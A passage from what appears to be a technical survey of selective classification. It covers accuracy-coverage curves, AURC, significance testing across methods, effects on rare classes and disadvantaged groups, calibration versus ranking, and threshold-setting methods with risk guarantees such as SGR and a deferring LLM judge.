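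| Method | Two classes, coverage 0.99 | Two classes, 0.70 | More classes, 0.99 | More classes, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several networks, average of highest probabilities | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| One network, highest probability | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Second model trained to predict the loss | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

With the second model, withholding 30% of the answers did not reduce the error on datasets with more than two classes. Part of the model's higher error may come from its design, which leaves only half of the training data for the classifier. Deep Gamblers had the highest relative error on two-class data, although it did well by AUGRC on CIFAR-10 in the study by Traub and colleagues, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence of a good result on another.

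To test the differences, Pugnana and colleagues ranked the methods and applied two standard tests. The Friedman test asks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. The Nemenyi test then sets the smallest gap in average rank that counts as significant for any pair. For m methods and N datasets, the gap is

q √(m(m + 1) / (6N)),

where q is about 3.5 for 18 methods at the 5% level. With 44 datasets, two methods must differ by about four places. With ten datasets they must differ by more than eight, so a small benchmark can hardly separate 18 methods at all.

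The averaged networks always ranked best, but between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable at the top, depending on the coverage and the type of task. Many claims of superiority from smaller studies therefore lack support, although the methods may still differ. The results also show that the highest class probability of a single network is a strong baseline.

### Robustness against uncertainty

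*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) compares eight confidence scores by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. Six estimate how uncertain a prediction is. The other two are robustness scores, which measure how much the model's learned probabilities can change before the prediction changes. One considers changes to the overall distribution, and the other, called local robustness, considers changes to the model's individual parameters.

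On 14 public datasets, local robustness had the largest area under the curve most often. With a naive Bayes classifier, it ranked first on six datasets, while no uncertainty score ranked first on more than three. With a classifier related to random forests, it ranked first on seven. When Detavernier and De Bock trained naive Bayes on only 50 examples and corrupted 20% of the feature values, local robustness ranked first on nine.

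Counting wins favors local robustness because the six uncertainty scores split their wins. In a direct comparison on naive Bayes with the ordinary training data, however, one of those scores, the average entropy of ten retrained models, beats local robustness on 8 of the 14 datasets and has a mean area 0.008 higher. A win count also ignores the size of each lead, so this score's 0.059 lead on the SPECT Heart data counts the same as a lead of 0.001.

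The advantage looks more solid in the other two settings. With the forest classifier, local robustness beats the entropy of the averaged predictions on 8 of 14 datasets and leads by 0.017 on average. With scarce, corrupted training data, it beats the same score on 10 of 14 and leads by 0.008. The results for ordinary training data come from a single split of each dataset and have no confidence intervals. The smallest dataset has 148 items, so a 40% test split contains about 59 items.

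### Uncertainty in a ranking

A different sample of test items might have reversed a small difference between two models. A paired bootstrap estimates how likely that is:

1. For each test item, store both models' confidence scores and whether each model was right.
2. Draw n items with replacement, keeping both models' results for an item together.
3. Sort each model's predictions again, recompute the measure for both and record the difference.
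4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form a 95% interval.

Keeping the results together matters because models tend to fail on the same items. Suppose two models label 1,000 items. Both are wrong on 60, only the first is wrong on another 40, and only the second is wrong on another 20. Their accuracies are 0.90 and 0.92. If the evaluator treats the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.013 and the 95% interval runs from −0.005 to 0.045. If the evaluator pairs the results by item, the standard error is 0.008 and the interval runs from 0.005 to 0.035, which excludes zero.

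The same procedure works for an area, accuracy at one coverage, or coverage at a target accuracy. The percentile interval in step 4 is the simplest version. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that an adjusted version, which corrects for bias and skew, contained the true value more often. Its tests covered segmentation and classification measures, so they do not show how large the improvement would be for AURC. With few labels, any of these intervals may be too wide to rank the models.

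Resampling test items doesn't measure the variation between training runs. A network trained again with another random seed makes different mistakes and may order them differently. This doesn't matter to a hospital choosing between two finished models, but a researcher who claims that one training method beats another needs several training runs of each. Pugnana and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of each test set but trained each method once per dataset and target coverage, so the spread they report for a dataset leaves out variation between runs. Their use of 44 datasets partly compensates for this, because a lucky run on one dataset has little effect on the average rank.

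Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Eighteen methods form 153 pairs, so if all the methods were equally good, separate tests at the 5% level would still find about eight significant differences on average. The Nemenyi test already corrects for this. With other tests, an evaluator can use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/153, the next with 0.05/152 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, since it limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* used it for a set of 99 tests.

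Looking for crossings also means comparing the models at many coverages. If two models are equally good, their measured curves will usually cross somewhere by chance. Choosing the coverage range before seeing the curves avoids most of this problem. To claim a real crossing, an evaluator should show that each model is significantly better in the part of the range where its curve is higher.

### Rare classes

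When one class is rare, accuracy can rise with withholding while the model's results on that class get worse. Suppose a model screens 100 patients, ten of whom have a tumour:

| | All 100 patients | Most confident 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found | 8 | 1 |
| Tumours missed | 2 | 2 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 85 | 56 |
| False alarms | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.50 |
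| Recall | 0.80 | 0.33 |

In this table, precision is the share of tumour predictions that are right, and recall is the share of accepted tumour patients whom the model identifies. The accuracy-coverage curve shows only the improvement from 0.93 to 0.95.

In *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, Fischer and Wollstadt (2023) plot precision and recall against coverage. They tested these curves on 102 patients with benign adrenal tumours and 45 with malignant ones. When the model accepted at least 80% of patients, the precision curve was much like the accuracy curve, but the recall curve had a different shape. At strict thresholds, accuracy rose while precision and recall fell. The researchers found similar declines on two benchmark datasets with classes of unequal size.

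However, recall on accepted cases can exaggerate the harm. In the table, it falls from 0.80 to 0.33 because seven patients whose tumours the model had detected now go to a specialist, but the model misses two tumours in both cases. Raising the threshold can never increase the number of tumours the model misses, so it helps to plot that number, as a fraction of all tumour patients, beside the recall curve.

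Withholding also changes which cases get an automatic answer. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on seven datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At a target coverage of 0.70, that class's share of accepted cases was less than half its share of all cases for 11 of the methods. A bank using one of these 11 would send a disproportionate number of applicants from the rarer class to manual review.

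The two methods that kept the ratio close to 1 both choose which cases to withhold by their effect on the ordinary ROC area, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022) developed this approach in *AUC-based Selective Classification* for uses such as credit scoring, where lenders care about ranking applicants by risk. It withholds cases whose scores fall between two bounds that depend on the distribution of scores, instead of cases with scores nearest 0.5. The better balance can come with more errors, since one of the two methods had a significantly higher error rate than the best methods in at least one test.

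### Groups that gain less

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested how withholding predictions affects different groups. They used five datasets where a misleading clue usually goes with the right label. One task is to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

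They divided each dataset into groups by label and clue, applied the same threshold to everyone and plotted a curve for each group. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models withheld more answers. The group with the lowest initial accuracy fared differently:

- On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs, its accuracy fell.
- On the chest X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, it rose at some coverages and fell at others.
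- On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half of all items. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

A gap could widen simply because the groups start at different accuracies, so Jones and colleagues built a neutral reference. At each threshold it keeps as many right and wrong answers as the real model, but picks them at random without regard to group. If the threshold keeps a share p of all right answers and a share q of all wrong ones, a group with initial accuracy a should reach about

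ap / (ap + (1 − a)q).

Suppose a model is 80% accurate overall, and its threshold keeps 57.5% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Coverage is then 0.5, and average accuracy rises to 92%. If the threshold keeps the same shares of right and wrong answers in a group that started at 65%, that group's accuracy should reach about 84%. In the experiments, the worst-off groups fell well short of this kind of reference because the models were too often confident in wrong answers about them.

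Training with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss, reduced the problem. Models trained this way had more equal accuracies across groups before any predictions were withheld. Withholding predictions then improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on every dataset, at close to the reference rate. Small gaps remained on the X-rays and the bird photographs.

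The method needs group labels for the training data, and developers often don't have them. An evaluator who has labels only for the test set can still plot a curve for each group at the shared thresholds. Each curve needs its own confidence interval, since a small group may have only a few accepted cases at low coverage.

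## Finding out why a model falls short of the ideal curve

A model's accuracy-coverage curve can lie below the ideal curve for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The ideal curve is the one that an ideal ordering of the same predictions would give. For a model with overall accuracy a, its height is 1 up to coverage a and a/c at any higher coverage c. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* defines the selective classification gap as the distance between the two curves:

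gap(c) = ideal accuracy at c − selective accuracy at c.

The excess AURC is the average gap over all coverages, while the gap at each coverage shows where the model falls short of the ideal curve. In the ten-item example, A's error at position 2 causes a gap of 0.5 at coverage 0.2, which shrinks to 0.125 at coverage 0.8. C has no gap up to coverage 0.4, and its gap peaks at 0.333 at coverage 0.6. B has no gap at any coverage, although it makes the most mistakes of the three.

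### Five sources of the gap

The paper attributes the gap to five sources and states that, with high probability, the measured gap is no larger than their sum:

gap(c) ≤ label noise + limited capacity + wrong ordering + finite data + remainder.

Let p(x) be the true probability that the model's answer on input x is right, and q(x) the same probability for the best possible answer. If an image shows a tumour with probability 0.7 and the model answers "healthy", q is 0.7 and p is 0.3.

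| Source | Definition at coverage c | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Average of 1 − q(x) on accepted inputs | Roughly, by collecting several people's labels for each item |
| Limited capacity | Average of q(x) − p(x) on accepted inputs | Only by comparison with a stronger model |
| Wrong ordering | Accuracy on the share c of inputs with the highest p(x), minus accuracy on the accepted inputs | At least the improvement that another score brings for the same predictions |
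| Finite data | C√(ln(1/δ)/n) for n test items, where 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds | By bootstrap, since the paper gives no value for the constant C |
| Remainder | Effects of incomplete training and of differences between training and test data | By retraining, and by testing on labelled data from both sources |

The finite-data formula uses the size of the whole test set, n, but selective accuracy at coverage c is computed from only cn answers. The formula therefore understates the uncertainty at low coverage.

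The capacity term in the table corrects the one in the paper. For classes 0 and 1, the paper averages the absolute difference between p(x) and the probability that the label is 1. On an input whose label is certainly 0, this gives the maximum penalty to a model that correctly answers 0 and no penalty to one that wrongly answers 1, so the printed bound can fail. Suppose every input has label 1 with probability 0.4 and the model always answers 1. With unlimited data, its gap at coverage 0.4 is 0.6, but the printed terms add up to 0.4. Using the corrected term brings the total to 0.6.

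Even the corrected bound is loose. The terms for label noise and limited capacity add up to the selective risk, and the gap can never exceed the selective risk because ideal accuracy is at most 1. The inequality would therefore hold without the ordering term. An evaluator can use the five sources as a checklist, but not as shares that add up to the gap.

The paper's proof contains an exact split that is more useful. Let best(c) be the accuracy on the share c of inputs with the highest p(x). No score computed from the inputs alone could do better on average. Then

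gap(c) = [ideal(c) − best(c)] + [best(c) − selective accuracy at c].

The difference between ideal(c) and best(c) comes from errors that nobody could foresee from the inputs. The rest of the gap is ordering error. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.7 on the other half, and no model could do better. At coverage 0.5, the ideal accuracy is 1, the best achievable is 0.9, and a random ordering gives 0.8. The random ordering's gap of 0.2 is half unforeseeable error and half ordering error, whereas the bound gives 0.3.

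If the input fully determines the label, p(x) is always 0 or 1 and best(c) equals ideal(c), so the whole gap is ordering error. A low-capacity model then makes more mistakes, but it has a gap only if it is at least as confident in some of them as in some of its correct answers.

### Experiments on noise and capacity

The researchers varied label noise in an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents of points. The accuracy-coverage curve fell as they spread the crescents into each other. It was also lower on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs whose labels human annotators disagreed about most.

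An experiment with Gemma 3, Google's family of open language models, gives an idea of the effect's size. The 4-billion-parameter version had an average gap of 0.107 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest, as judged by how well people and language models agreed. A random ordering has an average gap of at most 0.368, so the normalised AURC on the noisiest quarter was at least 0.86, close to chance. However, people and models can also disagree about questions that are hard but unambiguous, so this comparison does not isolate label noise.

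Larger models had smaller gaps. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the work, reports average gaps on CIFAR-100 of 0.086 for a small convolutional network, 0.033 for the larger ResNet-18 and 0.031 for the still larger WideResNet-50. Part of this fall may come from higher accuracy alone, because a model with few errors has little room for a large excess AURC. For Gemma, the published accuracies make it possible to check, using the normalisation of Cattelan and Silva:

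| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | Average gap | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

The larger Gemma model has a smaller gap to the ideal curve because it made fewer mistakes. Its confidence was no better at separating mistakes from correct answers.

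### Experiments on ordering and shift

To study ordering, the researchers compared four ways of obtaining a confidence score on CIFAR-100. They also measured calibration error, which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The figures are Rabanser's, with the average gap first and the calibration error second:

| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
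|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Average of five networks | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

Temperature scaling removed 94% of the small network's calibration error but only 1% of its gap from the ideal curve. Averaging five networks reduced the gap by 16% to 24%. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, had a smaller effect.

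Averaging and self-adaptive training also change the model's predictions, so their smaller gaps may partly reflect fewer errors. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023) similarly found that earlier methods with a special output for withholding answers did better mainly because their classifiers were better trained. The classifiers' ordinary class scores worked better than the special output for deciding which answers to withhold.

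A more direct test of ordering is to train a separate model to predict the classifier's errors. The researchers trained a small network to do this, using the internal features of a ResNet-18 and a held-out fifth of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the small network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence hardly changed as the classifier trained. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, the advantage grew substantially when confidence was the highest class probability, with or without temperature scaling. With averaged networks, it stayed near its starting value on all three datasets.

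These results suggest that the network contains information about its errors that the highest class probability doesn't capture. But the researchers measured the advantage in squared error, which also improves when the error predictor is better calibrated but ranks predictions no better. To test ranking alone, an evaluator can rank the same predictions once by highest class probability and once by predicted chance of error, then compare the two AURCs.

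To test distribution shift, the researchers used CIFAR-10C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images. Rabanser reports that the average gap rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity. Lower accuracy can't explain all of this rise, because a gap of 0.106 means a normalised AURC of at least 0.29 whatever the accuracy on the corrupted images, compared with about 0.08 on the clean images if the classifier was 95% accurate there. Shift also widened the gap in a cancer-detection test on tissue images from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

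None of the experiments isolates the effect of finite data or incomplete training.

### Why better calibration may not help

Calibration concerns the values of the confidence scores, while the accuracy-coverage curve depends only on their order. A strictly increasing rescaling changes every value and leaves the order alone, so the curve stays exactly the same. Suppose a classifier with several classes gives four answers, of which two are right:

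| Item | Right? | Original | Rescaled | Binned | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | No | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | No | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Mean confidence | | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AURC | | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.208 |

The original confidences average 0.75, but only half the answers are right. Subtracting 0.25 from each confidence removes this average overconfidence, but the selective accuracies remain 1, 0.5, 0.667 and 0.5. Swapping the original scores of items 2 and 3 instead gives an ideal ordering but doesn't change the average overconfidence.

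Binning replaces each confidence score with the accuracy of a group of predictions with similar confidence. Here the two most confident answers form one group and the two least confident form another, and half the answers in each group are right. All four scores become 0.50, which is perfectly calibrated, but the ties remove the ordering and AURC rises to 0.5. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, also creates ties wherever the curve is flat, and these can raise AURC too.

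*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* advises against binning and against rescaling each class's raw output separately, citing a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues which found that both lower failure AUROC. Rabanser had earlier recommended both as ways to improve the ordering.

Calibration still matters to anyone who treats the confidence as a probability, for instance when setting a threshold by Chow's rule.

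### When temperature scaling changes the order

With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the order. With more classes, dividing the raw outputs by T gives a highest probability of

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−dⱼ/T)),

where dⱼ is the gap between the top output and that of rival class j, and the sum runs over all the rivals. At low temperatures the closest rival dominates the sum. At high temperatures, e^(−d/T) is close to 1 − d/T, so the order depends on the total of the gaps.

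The paper gives an example with three classes. One image has raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3, so the other two classes are both 1 below the top one. Another has outputs of 0, −0.1 and −3, so one class is very close to the top and the other is far below. Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at a temperature of T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. The order reverses at about T = 1.7.

The paper argues that such swaps require finely tuned outputs and affect a vanishingly small share of inputs. They can happen more often than that, because two images swap whenever their confidences cross once between T = 1 and the fitted temperature, even if they aren't equal at the fitted temperature. In Galil and colleagues' ImageNet tests, scaling usually improved failure AUROC, but in the CIFAR-100 experiments it changed the gap by at most 0.001. Temperature scaling takes little compute, so it is worth trying,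 but it rarely fixes a poor ordering.

### Calibration error and AURC on Pap smears

The study by Albzour and Lam tests whether a better-calibrated model also has a better AURC. It reports these means over five folds:

| | Single network | Average of two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error before temperature scaling | 0.0527 | 0.0653 |
| Calibration error after temperature scaling | 0.0247 | 0.0339 |
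| AURC after temperature scaling | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |

The averaged model had the lower AURC in all five folds, although it was worse calibrated in four of them. Albzour and Lam explain that averaging pulls confidences towards the middle, which hurts calibration, but also weakens confident mistakes that only one of the networks makes.

Both networks were underconfident before scaling. Their fitted temperatures averaged 0.655 and 0.587, and a temperature below 1 raises confidence. Label smoothing during training probably contributed to the underconfidence. It may also have harmed the ordering, as Xia and colleagues found it did on other datasets.

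Temperature scaling roughly halved the calibration error of both models. It could not have changed the single network's AURC within any fold, because there are only two classes. It could change the averaged model's AURC, because Albzour and Lam scaled each network separately before averaging. This changed some of the averaged model's predicted labels and raised its accuracy from 97.06% to 97.27%. Fitting one more temperature to the averaged probabilities might have improved their calibration, and would have left the AURC in each fold unchanged.

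The AURC difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the folds share training data, which makes such a test overstate significance. Each fold also has only about 183 test images, so its calibration error is imprecise. The study shows that the two measures can disagree, but it compared only one pair of models, so it can't show how often they do. On CIFAR-100, averaging five networks improved both measures.

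### Matching symptoms to remedies

When poor ordering causes the gap, a score that tracks p(x) more closely can narrow it. *Know When to Abstain* derives such scores from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two groups apart. The ideal score is how common an input is among those the model gets right, divided by how common it is among those the model gets wrong. Ranking by this ratio gives the same order as ranking by p(x), so a good estimate of it would bring the curve close to best(c). The paper focuses on cases where the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

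A model can fall short for several reasons at once, and some remedies address more than one. Using a larger model, for instance, may improve both accuracy and ordering.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence does not match accuracy, but the curve is close to ideal | Poor calibration | Temperature scaling, with little or no change to the curve |
| Another score gives a clearly higher curve for the same predictions | Wrong ordering | Use that score, or average several networks |
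| The gap is widest on items that annotators label differently, and no score narrows it | Label noise | Relabel doubtful items and refer truly ambiguous ones to people |
| A stronger model has a higher curve and makes fewer errors | Limited capacity | A larger or pretrained model, or distillation |
| The gap is small on familiar data and large on data from a new source | Distribution shift | Retrain or reweight using data from the new source |
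| Deep dips at low coverage come and go between bootstrap samples | Too few test items, or a few wrong labels | Check the most confident errors and label more items |
| The curve changes markedly between training runs | Incomplete or unstable training | Train for longer, or average several saved versions |

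## Choosing a confidence threshold with a guarantee

An accuracy-coverage curve covers every threshold, but a deployed system uses only one. A user can choose it by setting a penalty for each withheld answer, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues showed that the best strategy for all three goals is to accept inputs in order of expected loss, lowest first, with only the cutoff differing. They also proved that the same classifier is optimal for all three: the one that predicts the label with the lowest expected loss.

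The cutoffs can differ even when the numbers look alike. Suppose the five inputs from the example of Chow's rule are now five equally common kinds of input, on which the model is right with probability 0.99, 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55:

| Goal | Kinds accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.1 | First two | 0.40 | 0.030 |
| Cap of 0.1 | First three, and 45% of the fourth | 0.69 | 0.100 |
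| Floor of 0.5 | First two, and half of the third | 0.50 | 0.054 |

The first three kinds have a total expected loss of 0.21, which is 0.09 below the 0.30 that the cap allows for three. The fourth kind has an expected loss of 0.30, which is 0.20 above the cap, so the system can accept 0.09/0.20 = 45% of it. A cap limits only the average loss, so the system can accept some doubtful answers if it has enough confident ones. The price rule suits a user who wants every answer to have at most a 10% chance of being wrong.

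The rest of this section mostly concerns the cap, where the aim is the highest coverage at a target risk.

### Why the best-looking threshold is optimistic

A threshold read off the test curve, at the highest coverage where the measured error rate is within the target, often gives an error rate above the target on new data. Suppose the target is 5% and a threshold has a true error rate of 6%. If it accepts 100 test items, it has a 44% chance of producing five errors or fewer and appearing to meet the target. Searching many thresholds for the highest coverage tends to select one whose measured error rate is below its true rate by chance.

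In the ten-item example, model B's seven most confident answers are right and its eighth is wrong. The evaluator set the threshold just below the seventh answer's confidence to exclude that error, so it was bound to show no errors on these items. Even for a threshold fixed in advance, seven right answers out of seven would rule out only error rates above 35%, at 95% confidence.

*Trust or Escalate* (2025) measured how often this method fails. GPT-4 judged which of two summaries people would prefer. The researchers used a calibration set of 500 items to choose the lowest confidence threshold at which GPT-4 agreed with people on 90% of the accepted items. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, agreement on the test items reached 90% in only 47.5% of the splits.

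### Selection with guaranteed risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), a procedure that replaces the measured error rate with an upper bound. The user chooses a target risk r* and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. SGR also needs m labelled items that were not used to train the classifier or its confidence score.

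1. Sort the items by confidence and put the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the n items that the threshold accepts and the k errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true error rate of accepted predictions.
4. If b is below r*, lower the threshold to accept more items. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, halving the remaining range each time, for log₂ m steps, rounded up.

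The bound b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′, summed over j = 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer among n accepted items if the true error rate is b. At any higher error rate, a result this good has probability below δ′. The bound is exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of an approximation.

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ′. For 300 accepted items and δ′ = 0.05, the bound is b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. With three errors, the measured error rate would be 1% and the bound would be about 2.6%.

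These figures apply to a single threshold. Each further threshold that SGR tests adds another chance of a lucky result, so SGR divides δ by the number of steps. With 1,000 labelled items, it takes ten steps, and δ′ falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The upper bound on the error rate after no errors in 300 accepted items then rises from 1.0% to 1.75%. Certifying an error rate below 1% takes 528 accepted items without an error, instead of 299.

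The correction has a gap. The proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, but SGR uses the labels from earlier steps to decide which threshold to test next. Dividing δ by the number of steps therefore doesn't strictly cover every path the search could take. There are two simple ways to close the gap:

- **Count every candidate.** The evaluator lists all the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels and divides δ by the length of the list.
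- **Test in a fixed order.** The evaluator starts with a strict threshold, moves to looser ones and stops at the first failure. *Trust or Escalate* uses this approach. It needs no division, because a bad threshold can get through only if the first bad one in the list passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ. The first threshold must accept enough items to be able to pass.

The published version of SGR also returns the last threshold it tested, even if that threshold failed. A program should instead return the last threshold that passed, or report that none did.

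Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with 93.5% accuracy answered 78.6% of the test images at a target risk of 1%, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. On ImageNet, they counted a prediction as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses. At a target risk of 2%, one network answered 59.4% of the images and got 1.89% of those wrong.

However, the bounds they report are too low for δ = 0.001. At the 1% target on CIFAR-10, about 3,911 of 5,000 calibration images passed the threshold, and about 31 of those were misclassified. Their formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for these counts, but the paper reports 0.99%. The ImageNet bound should be about 2.3% instead of 2%. The error rates on separate test images are still good evidence of how these thresholds performed, but a correct calculation would have led to stricter thresholds and lower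 coverage.

Gogulapati took the first approach to closing the gap, with a list of 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size. With entropy as the score and a target of 5%, coverage on the test set depended heavily on the number of labels:

| Calibration labels | Certified coverage |
|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% |
| 500 | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% |

With 1,000 labels, the chosen threshold accepted 846 calibration images, and the model got 15 of them (1.8%) wrong. The upper bound on the error rate was 4.0%, but it would have been about 2.7% if Gogulapati had tested only that threshold. The error rate on the test set was 2.05%, well below the target, so a shorter list of candidate thresholds would have allowed more coverage.

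### Identifying molecules

*When should we trust the annotation?* applies SGR to identifying molecules from mass spectra. The researchers set thresholds with δ = 0.001 on half of the test spectra and measured the results on the other half. The figures below are for the more accurate of their two model designs, under a strict criterion (the right molecule ranks first) and a lenient one (it ranks among the first 20).

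| Target risk | First: coverage | First: error rate | Top 20: coverage | Top 20: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | – | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 13.1% | 42.5% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 18.3% | 47.6% | 99.97% | 42.8% |

SGR kept every error rate below its target, but it found no threshold that guaranteed an error rate of at most 10% for the first-ranked molecule. The model ranks the right molecule first for only 17% of spectra, so there are few correct answers to select, even with a good confidence score. A chemist could use the system to produce shortlists, but could hardly rely on it to name molecules automatically.

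The guarantee may also be weaker than it looks for molecules new to the system. The binomial formula assumes independent items, but the test set has about six spectra per molecule, and a model that fails on one spectrum of a molecule will probably fail on others. The calibration half therefore provides less information than the same number of independent spectra would.

### Controlling the share of wrong labels in a batch

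*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for users who need to label one large batch of data and don't need a permanent threshold. The method controls the false discovery rate, here the expected share of wrong labels among those accepted without human review.

The method takes a human-labelled calibration set and picks out the items the model got wrong. Each new item gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of these mistakes where the model was at least as confident as it is in the new prediction. A small p-value means the model is rarely that confident when it is wrong.

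If a new label is wrong, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the model is wrong on a share π of M new items, and the method accepts every item with a p-value up to t. It will accept about Mπt wrong labels. If it accepts j labels in total, the estimated share of wrong ones is

Mπt / j.

The method estimates π from the calibration set and accepts as many labels as it can while keeping this ratio at or below the target. With 1,000 new items, π = 0.2 and t = 0.25, about 50 accepted labels would be wrong, which is about 7% if the method accepts 700. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in effect sets π to 1, which makes it far too cautious when the model is usually right.

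Huang and colleagues compared their method with SGR, using a target of 10% for the first two tasks below and 5% for the third. They allowed SGR's guarantee to fail with probability 0.2. The figures are means over 1,000 runs.

| Task and model | Errors without selection | New method: accepted | New method: wrong | SGR: accepted | SGR: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-34 | 26.7% | 64.6% | 9.8% | 58.0% | 7.5% |
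| MMLU exam questions, Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2% | 80.1% | 10.0% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-4B | 6.6% | 93.1% | 4.9% | 43.7% | 1.8% |

The new method accepted more labels each time, partly because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee limits the share of accepted labels that are wrong, averaged over repeated calibration sets and batches. A method that made no errors in nine batches and got half the accepted labels wrong in the tenth would average 5% and meet a 5% target. A batch with no accepted labels counts as having no errors, which also lowers the average.

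SGR guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of calibration data, that a fixed threshold's long-run error rate is within the target. A particular batch can still exceed the target by chance, but a threshold that meets the target in the long run can be reused for all future inputs. SGR therefore suits a service that answers one request at a time, while the batch method suits someone building a dataset once. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) found the same trade-off on ImageNet, where a guarantee that holds on average allowed less cautious thresholds than a high-probability one.

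### A judge that defers

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another, because asking people is slow and expensive. *Trust or Escalate* gives such judges a guarantee of agreement with people. A cheap model, Mistral-7B, first compares two answers. If its confidence is below a threshold, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system withholds judgement.

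The confidence score comes from having the model imitate several people. The model sees a few examples of preferences, judges the new pair, and repeats this with different examples. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to its preferred answer. With GPT-4 as the judge on one set of chatbot answers, this method had a failure AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 when using the model's own probability directly.

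The researchers set the thresholds with 500 human judgements and δ = 0.1. On real conversations with chatbots, the system achieved:

| Target agreement | Measured agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| 85% | 86.2% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 48.1% |

GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of pairs when it judged all of them, so it could not have met even the lowest target without withholding some judgements. At the lowest target, the two cheaper models made 88.1% of the accepted judgements. The system met the 85% target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits, in line with the guaranteed 90%.

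Agreement with people differs from correctness. Additional human judgements matched the majority 90% of the time on pairs the system judged and 82% of the time on pairs it declined to judge. The system was therefore declining to judge many of the comparisons on which people disagree. A developer who drops those pairs will compare chatbots mainly on the clearer cases.

### When deployment data differ from calibration data

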